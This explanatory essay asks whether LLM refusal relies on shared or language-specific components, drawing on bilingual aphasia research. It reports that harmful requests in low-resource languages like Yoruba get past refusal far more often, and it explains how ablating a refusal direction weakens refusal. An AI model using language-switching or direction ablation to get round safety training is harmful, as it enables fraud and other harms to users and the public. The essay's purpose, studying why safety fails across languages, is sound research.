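# Whether safety behaviour lives in shared or language-specific model components

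## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them further to answer questions helpfully and to decline requests that could lead to serious harm, which researchers call refusal. Most of the examples that teach refusal are in English, but people use the models in hundreds of languages, and refusal is much more reliable in some of them than in others. One way to find out why is to look for the parts of the model that refusal depends on. Each part may be a shared component, which does the same job in every language, or a language-specific component, which matters for one language or a few related ones and little for the rest.

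Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, will almost certainly refuse a request in English for help with a fraud, but it will probably answer the same request in Yoruba, a West African language with little text online despite its tens of millions of speakers. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model with 572 harmful requests in English and in 13 other languages. Its compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that it answered, was 1.9% in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. On the same requests, the rate rose from 0.4% in English to 56.6% in Yoruba for Google's Gemma-2-9B, and from 9.6% to 74.0% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

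Two different faults would produce those numbers. The model may not recognise that a request in Yoruba is harmful, or it may recognise the harm much as it does in English but still not refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that nobody can tell from the model's answers alone which fault is present. If the model doesn't recognise the harm, it presumably has to learn something new about harm in Yoruba. If it recognises the harm and can already refuse, but Yoruba requests don't trigger the refusal, a much smaller correction might be enough.

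The test itself may also be at fault. Wang and colleagues produced their non-English requests with Google Translate, checked them by translating them back, and had an automatic judge grade English translations of the replies. Errors can enter at each step. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined safety prompts that a language model had translated without further correction, and found errors in 71% of the Bengali sample and 36% of the Malay. A reply that counts as compliance may also be of little use to a criminal. According to *The Language Barrier* (2024), models tend to give less relevant replies in low-resource languages, which have very little training text. These problems seem unlikely to explain a jump from 2% to 83%, but they are a good reason not to rely on small differences between languages.

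### How models learn to refuse

A model learns its languages during pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. It also learns whatever that text contains about fraud, including why people object to it. But a pretrained model does not reliably refuse anything. Refusal comes from later training stages, called post-training.

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write good replies to many requests, including refusals of harmful ones. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make those replies more probable. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors" among the material the company used after pretraining.

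The next stage is training on preferences. Annotators compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to score replies. The standard version models the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the replies' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The language model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs.

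Neither stage has a term for language. If every harmful request in the training data is in English, training rewards refusing English requests, and whether the model also refuses in Yoruba depends on which weights changed and whether Yoruba text uses them. *MPO* (2025) measured one symptom of this with 100 safety-related preference pairs, machine-translated from an English collection. For three open models, it computed the reward gap, which is roughly how much a model favours the safe reply over the unsafe one. Across the six languages chosen, the gap was markedly smaller in the lower-resource ones. The gap correlated only partly with how often harmful requests succeeded.

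Safety training data are biased towards English because the well-known public collections are in English, and creating preference data in another language requires annotators who are fluent in it and understand the safety policy. Translating the existing collections costs far less. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined published reports on 24 leading models. Twenty of the models were widely multilingual, but only five of the reports described safety training in more than one language. The alignment data that developers did describe were mainly in English or Chinese. Translation may not be an adequate substitute, since *The Language Barrier* found that training on safety data in low-resource languages brought little or no improvement.

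A refusal in a commercial product can come from something other than the trained weights. xAI puts a fixed reminder of its safety policy before each conversation through its API and filters what users send. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights, but the public one has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. The question of shared and language-specific components concerns only the model, but testing such a product in Yoruba measures the model together with any added prompts and filters. If a filter handled Yoruba badly, the results would look the same from outside as if the model did.

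### The gap between languages in current models

Refusal rates are lower on average in languages with less training text. Across 23 languages and three open models, Aziz and colleagues found a refusal rate of 87.9% for high-resource languages and 43.9% for low-resource ones. Individual languages don't always follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 10.0% of harmful requests in Thai but 29.2% in Korean and 25.0% in Japanese, even though Japanese has plenty of training text.

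LinguaSafe makes the same point with more data. Its 45,000 entries cover 12 languages and include native text, translations, and translations adapted to local culture. In separate tests, models identify harmful content in multiple-choice questions and respond to requests as they would to a user. Ning and colleagues combine the results into a vulnerability score, where lower is safer. The table gives scores for four of their nine models in six of the languages.

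| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Thai | Hungarian | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 27.6 | 18.9 | 18.6 | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 23.5 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 | 36.4 | 33.2 | 38.7 | 34.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 26.7 | 23.4 |

The scores that Ning and colleagues report support only a weaker version of their claim that most models do significantly better in English. English is the safest language for only four of the nine models, and Qwen2.5-7B scores better in nine of the other eleven languages than in English. GPT-4o does worse in Hungarian, which the benchmark classes as medium-resource, than in Bengali, classed as low-resource. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's good scores in Arabic and Thai should count for less, because in those languages it also readily treated harmless material as dangerous. Some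 of the test material is native to each language, so differences in scores between languages may partly come from differences in the questions.

Averages hide large differences between languages here. GPT-4o's mean over the twelve languages is 21.2, but its result in Hungarian is much worse. Yong and colleagues discuss the choice between average and worst-case scores for this kind of reason.

The models in LinguaSafe date from 2024 and early 2025. More recently, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested ten leading models on 6,000 prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics, with versions in 12 Indic languages, and found cross-language agreement of just 12.8%. Inconsistency also occurs in languages with plentiful training text. *LLMs Lost in Translation* reports significant inconsistencies among ten models on 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian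 and Spanish. Llama 3.2, for example, was notably unsafe in Italian on prompts about tax crime. That result would be hard to explain if English safety training simply became less effective the more a language differed from English.

Developers' headline results for the strongest models of 2026 are less detailed. The executive summary of Anthropic's September system card gives no refusal rates by language. It reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The card notes elsewhere that "output quality varies by language", but the two tests under its multilingual performance heading are in the capabilities chapter. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, from the same month, describes the model in similarly general terms as safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenging requests and less prone to unnecessary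 refusals. A model could improve overall in this way without improving in Yoruba. Official bodies have meanwhile begun joint exercises to develop a common method for multilingual safety tests, partly to learn how well a language model can replace human graders, which matters for nearly every figure above.

### The parts inside a model

We need names for a model's parts to describe where refusal happens. When the model receives the Yoruba request for help with a fraud, it splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then processes these lists through a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and has 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it instead of replacing it, information from an early layer, such as the fact that the text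 is Yoruba, remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token to another. A head might carry information about the Yoruba word for fraud to the end of the request, where the model begins its reply. Neurons are single units in the other half of the layer, and each becomes active for certain patterns. One might respond to common Yoruba verb forms, another to deception in any language. In a mixture-of-experts model, which Llama-3.1-8B is not, that half of the layer consists of many parallel blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The Yoruba request and its English version could therefore pass through different experts.

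To find a direction, researchers treat the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. They average the points that a model produces for many harmful requests, then subtract the average for many harmless ones. The resulting direction runs from harmless towards harmful, and the fraud request should lie further along it than a request for a recipe. When removing this direction also reduces refusal, researchers call it the refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues call the same quantity the harmfulness direction.

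Features are also directions, but researchers don't choose in advance what they represent. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the residual stream from a small number of active features out of a very long list, then inspect which texts activate each feature. One feature might respond to fraud in both English and Yoruba, while another that responds to fraud only in English would be a candidate for a language-specific component.

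### From activity to dependence

If a researcher finds a neuron that becomes active whenever a Yoruba request is harmful, this shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information when it refuses. The neuron may not affect anything later in the network. Aziz and colleagues found many cases of roughly this kind, in which they could detect harmfulness from the residual stream even though the model went on to answer the request.

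Showing that a behaviour depends on a component requires intervening on the model. Ablation, or computational lesioning, means removing a component or setting it to zero and seeing what the model can no longer do. Ablating a direction replaces the residual stream state h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the direction scaled to length one. For example, with two numbers instead of 4,096, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h·v is 3 and ablation leaves (0, 4), which removes everything along v and keeps the rest unchanged. Steering adds λ times the direction, giving h + λv, so with λ equal to 2 the same state becomes (5, 4). If steering makes the model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, the direction can cause refusal.

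Both methods can mislead. Ablating a component might stop refusals in Yoruba because the model can no longer process Yoruba at all, so careful researchers also check harmless requests and ordinary output. Wang and colleagues, for instance, discarded candidate directions whose removal disturbed the model's general behaviour too much. An ablation may also show no effect because a second component does the same job. Strong enough steering can produce refusals through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

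Differences in how often a model refuses in each language make it harder to tell whether a component is shared. A component looks shared if ablating it lowers refusal by similar amounts in English and Yoruba, and language-specific if refusal falls in only one of them. But Llama-3.1-8B already answers 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, so a small drop there may mean only that it rarely refused to begin with. One would have to compare the drop with the number of refusals before ablation.

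All of this requires access to the weights, so most of the internal evidence comes from open models with about 7 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The three models that Wang and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues both study have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and came out in 2024. They are far weaker than the models most people now use, and probably understand Yoruba less well. Better understanding of a language might allow harmful requests in it to trigger a refusal mechanism the model already has, in which case results from the small models would overstate the problem. It might also make the answers more useful to someone who gets past the refusal. Behavioural tests of the large models can measure the first effect but cannot show which components produced it.

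## What brain damage and recovery show about bilingual speakers

About a century before anyone could ablate part of a language model, neurologists were asking whether a person's languages depend on the same parts of the brain. Most of their evidence comes from bilingual stroke patients, whose losses in each language can be compared. If both languages rely on the same tissue, a stroke should impair both, but if each has its own tissue, some patients should lose one and keep the other. Doctors see both outcomes, and researchers still disagree about what it means when a patient loses only one language.

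Aphasia is a language impairment caused by damage to a limited part of the brain. It can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing (Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik, 2026, *Broca's biases in modern aphasiology*). About a third of stroke survivors have it (Russell-Meill, Marte and colleagues, 2025, *Navigating the Complexity of Bilingual Aphasia*). A very common symptom is difficulty finding words. A patient may recognise a dog and know that it barks but be unable to produce the word "dog", which is why many of the studies below ask people to name pictures. "Bilingual" in this research usually means that someone regularly used two languages before the injury, even if they spoke one much better than the other.

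### Ribot, Pitres and the patterns of recovery

The French psychologist Théodule Ribot argued in the nineteenth century that brain damage is more likely to destroy recent memories than old ones, because recent memories are less firmly established. Ribot's law applies this idea to languages and predicts that the language a person learned first should survive best. The French neurologist Albert Pitres proposed instead that patients tend to recover the language most familiar to them at the time of the injury. Both rules predict Italian for someone who has lived in Italy all their life, but they differ for someone who left Italy at twenty and has spoken mainly French for the forty years since. Ribot's law still predicts Italian for that person, while Pitres' rule predicts French.

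Neither rule allows for equal impairment in both languages, which is the most common result in several reviews. The neurolinguist Michel Paradis collected 132 cases published in the 1990s and sorted them into five patterns. Kuzmina, Goral and colleagues (2019) give his figures in *What Influences Language Impairment in Bilingual Aphasia?*

| Pattern | What happens | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
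| Parallel | Both languages suffer similarly and return at the same rate | 81 | 61% |
| Differential | One language suffers more, relative to the patient's earlier level | 24 | 18% |
| Blended | The patient systematically mixes features of the two languages | 12 | 9% |
| Selective | One language does not return | 9 | 7% |
| Successive | One language begins to return only after the other has recovered as far as it will | 6 | 5% |

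Paradis also described a sixth pattern, antagonistic recovery, in which one language gets worse as the other improves. In a few patients the pattern then reverses, sometimes repeatedly.

The 61% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a typical bilingual will recover both languages together. Of the 132 cases, 99 came from two group studies, one of 50 speakers of Catalan and Spanish and the other of 49 speakers of Galician and Spanish. Nearly all of these people had learned two closely related languages early in life and spoke both well. The review also combined stroke and tumour cases and had no explicit criterion for when two impairments counted as equal.

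Franco Fabbro's later study of 20 people who spoke Friulian and Italian produced a similar figure. He judged 13 to be similarly impaired in both languages, four to be worse in their second and three to be worse in their first. But he ran a separate significance test for each patient, and 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold can be expected to produce about one false difference by chance. Kuzmina and colleagues also point out that one of the three patients classed as worse in their first language did not reach the threshold. These patients had also all learned both languages as young children.

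Some cases contradict both Ribot's and Pitres's rules. Aglioti and colleagues studied a woman with damage mainly to the left basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. She had lost more of her first language than of her second, which she had rarely practised. *The Role of the Cognitive Control System in Recovery from Bilingual Aphasia* (Radman, Mouthon and colleagues, 2016) discusses her case and reports on five new patients, all of whom had learned their second language after the age of six. Three improved in both languages over three months, one improved only in the first language and one only in the second.

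### Which language survives better

Kuzmina and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to answer the question quantitatively. They found 65 papers published between 2000 and 2018 that gave usable test scores in two languages, covering 130 patients who all had aphasia from a single stroke. They excluded six people who had learned both languages from birth, since neither language came first, and five whose scores were too imprecise, leaving 119 patients.

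Each patient's results were pooled across tasks such as naming pictures, following spoken commands and repeating words. The proportion of correct answers in the first language was then divided by the proportion in the second, so a ratio of 1 means equal performance. For example, a patient with 55% correct in the first language and 50% in the second would have a ratio of 1.10. The average ratio for the whole group was 1.10 overall, 1.06 for understanding speech and 1.10 for speaking.

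| Group | Patients | Ratio, first to second language | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 119 | 1.10 | 1.05–1.15 |
| Learned second language before 7 | 44 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.07 |
| Learned second language at 7 or later | 75 | 1.16 | 1.10–1.23 |
| More proficient in first language | 27 | 1.16 | 1.06–1.26 |
| Equally proficient | 63 | 1.06 | 1.01–1.12 |
| More proficient in second language | 4 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.87 |
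| Used first language more | 27 | 1.19 | 1.09–1.30 |
| Used both equally | 52 | 1.09 | 1.02–1.16 |
| Used second language more | 24 | 0.95 | 0.87–1.04 |
| Languages from different families | 29 | 1.12 | 1.03–1.23 |
| Languages from the same family | 90 | 1.09 | 1.03–1.15 |

The clearest difference is between people who learned their second language before the age of seven and people who learned it later. Kuzmina and colleagues chose this cutoff partly by looking at a plot of the results, which can exaggerate a contrast. But the effect also appeared across the whole sample when they treated age as a continuous variable. Among the late learners, the exact age mattered only for speaking.

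The results also partly support Pitres. Patients who had used their second language more showed no advantage for their first, and those who had also learned the second language early did significantly better in it, with a ratio of 0.86. Among late learners, the differences between the usage groups were not statistically significant, but the ratios fell in the order Pitres would expect (1.20, 1.12 and 1.06). Only 11 late learners had used their second language more, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

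Proficiency before the stroke significantly affected only speaking, where the ratio was 1.23 for people who had been better in their first language and 1.03 for people who had been equally good in both. The 0.70 ratio comes from four patients, all of whom had learned both languages early.

The similarity of a patient's two languages made no detectable difference to how equally a stroke affected them. If related languages shared more of the brain than unrelated ones, one might expect a stroke to affect them more equally. The measure of similarity was crude, since it counted any two Indo-European languages, such as German and Spanish, as similar. But a finer three-level version gave the same result. Similarity may still matter for particular words or constructions. Fabbro's patients, for instance, often dropped pronouns in Friulian where Italian allows it but Friulian does not.

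Patients varied widely around all these averages. The standard statistic for spread between cases was 1,025, when measurement error alone would have produced roughly 118. Age, language use and proficiency account for some of this variation, but a doctor could not predict much about an individual patient from the table.

The data on late learners' first-language advantage probably do not challenge the view that both languages share the same neural basis, although Kuzmina and colleagues think they do. If someone could name 90% of a set of pictures in Spanish and 78% in English before a stroke, and the stroke halved both scores, they would now name 45% and 39%. The ratio would be unchanged at about 1.15. By Paradis's definition this is parallel impairment, but in the meta-analysis it would count as better preservation of Spanish. Kuzmina and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open how much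 of the gap in late learners existed before the stroke.

Late learners who had reportedly been equally good in both languages still had a ratio of 1.09. This seems to answer the objection, but the reports came mostly from patients and sometimes from their families, and none of the studies had a formal language test from before the stroke. Russell-Meill and colleagues describe a comparison of seven language-history questionnaires in which one participant ranked among the most bilingual on two and among the least bilingual on two others. An error of that kind could easily hide a 9% gap.

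Publication may also bias the evidence, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient who has lost one language than one who has lost a similar amount of both. Kuzmina and colleagues could partly check this. Half of their cases came from papers on other subjects, such as particular grammatical errors, and these did not differ significantly from cases in papers about differences between languages. This is reassuring about the average ratio, but it does not help with rarer patterns such as alternation, for which nobody knows how many unremarkable patients went unreported.

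Later reviewers have interpreted the meta-analysis somewhat differently. Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik conclude that it supports Ribot's law overall and Pitres' rule in part, though Norvik also worked on the meta-analysis. Russell-Meill and colleagues are more cautious about the role of age. People who learn a second language before seven have often grown up surrounded by it, while many later learners are adult immigrants, so the apparent effect of age may partly reflect other differences between the groups. People also remember when they started school in a new country more easily than how well they spoke the language. Russell-Meill and colleagues cite an analysis in which a combined estimate of earlier proficiency explained 33% of the variation in patients' vocabulary and meaning scores in the first language and 38% in the second.

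The evidence also comes from few languages. According to two counts cited by Martínez-Ferreiro and Norvik, about 60% of aphasia papers in the 2010s used data from English, and two decades of research covered only 0.7% of the world's languages.

### Lost words or lost access

A patient who cannot name a dog in French may have lost the French word, or may still have it but be unable to retrieve it or to suppress the other language. Pitres suspected that a missing language was often inhibited rather than destroyed. The psychologist David Green and the neuroscientist Jubin Abutalebi later developed this idea into a theory of language control. Similarly, a language model that complies with a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it without refusing.

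Vivid evidence for lost access comes from two patients whom Paradis, Goldblum and Abidi described in 1982. Sajid, Friston and colleagues (2020) retell one of the cases in *Neuromodulatory Control and Language Recovery in Bilingual Aphasia*. A.D., a 48-year-old nun who spoke French and Arabic, injured the left side of her brain in a moped accident in Morocco. At first she could not speak at all. Later, in a French hospital, she could speak and name pictures only in her first language one day and only in her second the next. Throughout, she understood both languages well and could repeat words in both.

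On some days she could translate into the language she couldn't otherwise speak, but not into the one she could speak. The table shows the days with translation results, counted from the first day her first language was clearly better.

| Day | Better language for naming | Translation into first language | Translation into second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | Bad | Good |
| 3 | Second | Excellent | Poor |
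| 11 | Second | Very poor | Very poor |
| 24 | Second, or equal | Poor | Poor |
| 25 | Second, or equal | Poor | Good |

It's hard to see how the loss of words could explain this. A brain does not relearn a language overnight and lose it again the next day, and A.D. must have had the words of her weaker language if she could translate into it. But the alternation is better established than the odd translations. Only days 2 and 3 clearly show her translating better into her weaker language, and by day 25 she translated well into the language she spoke at least as well as the other. The second patient's stronger language also changed, but over weeks instead of days. In the third week, that patient translated excellently into the first language and very poorly into the second, even though the second was by then at least as good for naming. A week later, translation was excellent in both directions.

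Green's explanation assumes that both languages become active whenever a bilingual speaks. To name a picture in French, A.D. would have to suppress the Arabic word for it. To translate an Arabic word into French, she would instead have to stop herself from repeating the word she had just heard. Green proposed that each kind of suppression draws on its own limited resource, which runs down with use and recovers with rest. On a day when A.D. couldn't suppress Arabic well enough to name pictures in French, she might still have been able to stop herself from repeating an Arabic word and translate it into French.

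Sajid and colleagues, including Green, tested a version of this idea in a computer simulation. Their program handled twelve concepts, each with one word in each of two languages, and had to name pictures, repeat words and translate. The researchers damaged it by making it less certain about the causes of what it heard in one language. On a day when the damage affected the first language, the program could no longer name pictures in that language or translate out of it, but it could still translate into that language and repeat words in both. These results match A.D.'s on day 3.

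The simulation shows that one fault in control could produce this combination without destroying any words. It does not explain the alternation, because the researchers moved the damage from one language to the other between simulated days. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that other changes to the program might have reproduced the same behaviour.

Involuntary switching suggests the same thing. Kong, Abutalebi and colleagues, in *Executive and Language Control in the Multilingual Brain* (2014), distinguish pathological switching, which is changing language between sentences, from pathological mixing, which is changing language within a single utterance. Healthy bilinguals do both, so these count as symptoms only when the speaker cannot prevent them. S.J., a patient who spoke Friulian and Italian, could still process clauses normally in both languages but kept switching to Friulian with people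 who knew only Italian. The obvious interpretation is that S.J. kept both languages but lost some control over which one came out.

Radman and colleagues looked for that control system with brain scans. Their five patients named pictures in each language about one month after the injury and again three months later. The researchers then used dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method that estimates how strongly activity in one brain region influences another. They studied the links between areas that produce words and areas that select one language and suppress the other, including the anterior cingulate cortex, the left caudate and part of the prefrontal cortex. These links were stronger for whichever language had recovered better, and similar for both languages in patients whose languages had recovered in parallel. An earlier case study by Abutalebi and colleagues found that such links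 strengthened for the language a patient practised in therapy.

Such scans cannot show which change came first. Stronger links might help a language recover, or a patient who can find more words might engage the control areas more. The sample was also very small. Radman and colleagues recruited eleven people but analysed only five. All five improved in at least one language, but only two improved on tests of language control.

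The control theory is also hard to test because it can explain almost any pattern of recovery. If the brain inhibits both languages equally, they will recover in parallel, and if the inhibition moves between them, the languages will alternate. A permanently raised threshold for activating one language would look like selective loss, and too little inhibition would produce mixing. To test the theory, researchers need to measure control separately from language, and few have done so. When Aglioti and colleagues gave their patient a card-sorting task that requires changing rules, she performed normally, which suggests that any control problem was confined to language. But they tested her a year after the stroke, and her brain might have reorganised by then.

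Two papers in *The Cognitive Neurology of Bilingualism in the Age of Globalization*, a special issue edited by Abutalebi and Weekes (2014), disagree about whether language control and general cognitive control share a system. Kong and colleagues found that trouble with one occurred together with trouble with the other, while Dash and Kar argued for separate systems that interact. Russell-Meill and colleagues found that some patients with poor general control still choose between their languages strategically when they are free to switch, so selecting a language may not require much deliberate suppression.

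Failed access seems to be the only good explanation for patients like A.D., and the most natural one for S.J. The evidence for it is much weaker when a patient loses one language and never gets it back, because words that a patient can never reach again are hard to tell apart from words that no longer exist.

### Electrical stimulation during surgery

A stroke destroys the tissue that a particular artery supplies, so functions that depend on that tissue tend to disappear together. Two languages could therefore be impaired together even if they used separate, neighbouring areas. By contrast, researchers who make artificial lesions in language models can choose what to remove.

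Surgeons can, within limits, choose which site in the brain to disrupt. Before removing a tumour or a source of epileptic seizures, they sometimes wake the patient and apply a weak current to one small site on the brain's surface at a time while the patient names pictures. If the patient can't name pictures while the current is on but can again once it is off, naming presumably depends on that site. Repeating the test in a second language shows whether the site matters for naming in both languages.

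Disturbing some sites impairs only one language, but Russell-Meill and colleagues conclude from these studies that the same sites typically support both. Impairing one language doesn't necessarily show that its words are stored at that site, because the weaker language may fail under a disturbance that the stronger one can withstand. A double dissociation would be more convincing evidence of separate sites. In that case, disturbing one site would impair only the patient's first language, and disturbing another would impair only the second.

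Shared sites are also less conclusive than they look, because the stimulating current affects many neurons at once. Russell-Meill and colleagues describe a theory in which the two languages produce different patterns of activity in the same region's neurons. Stimulation would then disrupt both languages even if few neurons behaved the same way in each. The patients are also unusual, because a slow-growing tumour or years of epilepsy may have changed where language sits in the brain.

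Scans of healthy bilinguals often show wider activity for the second language than for the first, especially in people who learned it late, and some of the extra activity is in control areas. Russell-Meill and colleagues attribute most of the activity that looks language-specific to differences in proficiency, use and effort. They think the two languages share most of their neural resources, and that how much they overlap depends on the person's history.

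### Whether therapy in one language helps the other

If practising "dog" in English also helps a patient to say *perro* in Spanish, the two words probably depend on something in common. Therapists usually treat a bilingual patient in one language, so researchers can check whether the other improves too. In semantic feature therapy, the patient sees a picture, works through facts about the object, such as its category and use, and practises retrieving its name. The facts are the same in any language, but the patient practises only the word in the treated language.

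Goral and colleagues combined 40 studies with 85 multilingual patients, and Russell-Meill and colleagues report the results. Therapy improved the treated language by 0.36 standard deviations (Hedges' g) and the untreated one by 0.14, which is small by the usual conventions. The same review lists effects of 0.18 to 0.43 for languages learned at different ages and presents them as transfer between languages. An average of 0.14 cannot come from groups whose averages are all higher, so those figures probably include gains in the treated language. The highest was for 11 people treated in a language they had learned in adulthood, which had become their main language before the stroke, so Pitres would have expected them to respond well.

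Transfer between languages seems to depend on which words were practised. Lee and Faroqi-Shah analysed 17 studies of word-finding therapy with 39 bilingual patients. Translations of the practised words improved, but other words in the untreated language did not improve significantly, even when their meanings were related. Russell-Meill and colleagues call this improvement in translations medium, while Scimeca, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of word retrieval errors during semantic feature-based therapy*, call it marginal. Scimeca and colleagues also found that translations improved among their own 48 Spanish-English patients, who each had 20 sessions.

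Patients again differed in ways that the averages don't show. In *Telerehabilitation for Word Retrieval Deficits in Bilinguals With Aphasia* (2021), Peñaloza and colleagues report that 13 of 15 patients improved significantly on the words they had practised, but only five improved on the translations, four of them by a large amount. Marte and colleagues trained a statistical model on data from 48 patients to predict who would benefit in the untreated language. The best predictors were how much of that language the patient still had and the patient's scores on general cognitive tests.

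Goral and Lerman, in *Variables and Mechanisms Affecting Response to Language Treatment* (2020), explain transfer through spreading activation. Practising "dog" strengthens the concept of a dog, which is also connected to *perro*. This would explain why the untreated language improves less, since the patient practises the concept and the English word but not the link from the concept to the Spanish word. Damage to the control system might weaken transfer further, or reverse it, if the practised word interferes with the other.

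Some of the apparent transfer may come from patients translating silently during therapy, or from the practice they get when researchers test the words in both languages before each session, as they often do. One patient in the BiLex study below was already improving in the untreated language before therapy began, so the researchers left that patient out of the transfer analysis. Comparing translations with unrelated control words helps to separate real transfer from general recovery. In the analysis by Lee and Faroqi-Shah, the gains were confined to translations of practised words, which is hard to explain by general recovery alone.

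### Simulating damage and therapy with BiLex

BiLex is a small neural network built to represent one bilingual person's vocabulary. Grasemann, Peñaloza and colleagues (2021) used it to simulate 13 Spanish-English patients in *Predicting language treatment response in bilingual aphasia using neural network-based patient models*. It has one shared map for the meanings of 638 nouns and a separate map for the sounds of the words in each language, with connections between all three. To name a picture, the network activates a meaning and passes that activity to the map for the chosen language. The design assumes that a bilingual's two languages share meanings but keep word forms separate, so a good fit cannot prove that they do.

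The researchers trained a copy of the network for each patient on the mix of Spanish and English that the patient had reported hearing and using over a lifetime. They then deleted a growing circle of units from the meaning map until the network scored as badly as the patient on a test of matching related concepts. In most cases, the damaged network could still name more pictures than the patient, so the researchers also deleted units from the sound maps. Matching ten of the 13 patients required damage to all three maps. The final networks reproduced the patients' scores almost perfectly, as expected, because the researchers had adjusted the damage to match them.

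Predicting the response to therapy was a harder test. Grasemann and colleagues retrained each damaged network in the language of the patient's therapy, using settings fitted to the other 12 patients. From the fourth session on, the predictions explained between 54% and 82% of the variation in the treated language. They were less accurate for the untreated language, where the networks generally underestimated transfer, though they predicted some in four of the six patients who had shown any. With so few examples, the fitting process may have favoured the much larger gains in the treated language. The researchers also suggest that the networks might lack one of the routes by which practice in one language helps the other.

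Gray and Kiran's study of 19 Spanish-English patients raises doubts about the simplest version of a shared store of meanings. Patients with problems mainly at the level of words had lost similar amounts of both languages, while those who also had trouble with meaning had lost unequal amounts. In BiLex, damage to the meaning map reduces naming in both languages, so one might expect trouble with meaning to affect both about equally. Perhaps a weaker language needs a clearer signal from the concept, so the same damage to meaning affects it more.

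Reviewers differ on how much such simulations have established. *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* praises an earlier version, DISLEX, for closely matching 17 individual patients. Chen, Cao and Cheng (2026), in *Computational Models for Bilingual Aphasia*, are more critical. They complain that over half of the 12 simulation studies they found, including the BiLex work, reported no quantitative measures of performance. That is unfair to Grasemann and colleagues, who reported several and tested their predictions on patients left out of the fitting. Scimeca and colleagues' 48 patients came from a randomised trial of a more demanding use of BiLex, choosing the language for each patient's therapy.

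Chen and colleagues make a stronger criticism when they note that only the simulation by Sajid and colleagues deals with switching and translation. BiLex has no control system, so it treats every deficit as a loss of units or connections and could not reproduce a patient like A.D. This may have affected its predictions for two of the 13 patients. To match their test scores, Grasemann and colleagues had to delete almost every unit in either the meaning map or the sound map for the treated language. The networks then failed to improve with retraining, although the patients improved a little. Grasemann and colleagues think larger maps would solve the problem by allowing finer damage. Another possibility is that these patients had kept more words than they could produce, in which case deleting the units was the wrong way to simulate their strokes.

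## What shared and separate components would each predict

Michel Paradis's *What Bilingual Aphasia Tells Us About Language Processing in the Unilingual Brain* takes an intermediate view of the bilingual brain, in which each language is a subsystem of one larger language system. Stroke patients can lose one language and keep the other, so each must form a unit at some level. But bilinguals also mix languages fluently, and using a word in one language can make a related word in the other easier to retrieve, so both must belong to a larger system. A language model's refusals could have a similar structure or a simpler one, and each possibility predicts different failures outside English.

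### Three possible designs

If safety behaviour is shared, the same components produce refusals in every language. The model still has to extract the meaning of a request written in Yoruba, for example, but after that the language doesn't affect whether it refuses.

If the components are separate, each language has its own for refusal. English safety training builds the English components, and the Yoruba components develop only from Yoruba examples.

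With a shared core, one set of components determines whether the model refuses a request in any language, but the routes into and out of that core are language-specific. The model could fail to refuse a harmful Yoruba request if it understands the request but the signs of harm don't activate the core. It could also fail if the core activates but the model doesn't produce a refusal.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) favour a design like the shared core. In their example, a model correctly answered a general-knowledge question in a language with less training text, but complied with a harmful request in the same language. They conclude that the harmful request did not reach the components for refusal. The example is only suggestive, because a factual question may be easier to understand than a request whose harm depends on its details.

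| Event | Single system | Separate systems | Shared core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a component found in English | Refusal falls in every language | Refusal falls in English only | Refusal falls everywhere if the component is in the core, and in English only if it is on an English route |
| Training safety in English only | Refusal improves in every language the model understands | Refusal improves in English only | Refusal improves in languages whose routes already work |
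| Damaging safety in one language | Refusal falls in every language | Refusal falls in that language only | Damage to the core spreads, but damage to a route does not |
| Adding a new language | Refusal works once the model understands the language | Refusal needs its own training in that language | Refusal works once routes connect the language to the core |
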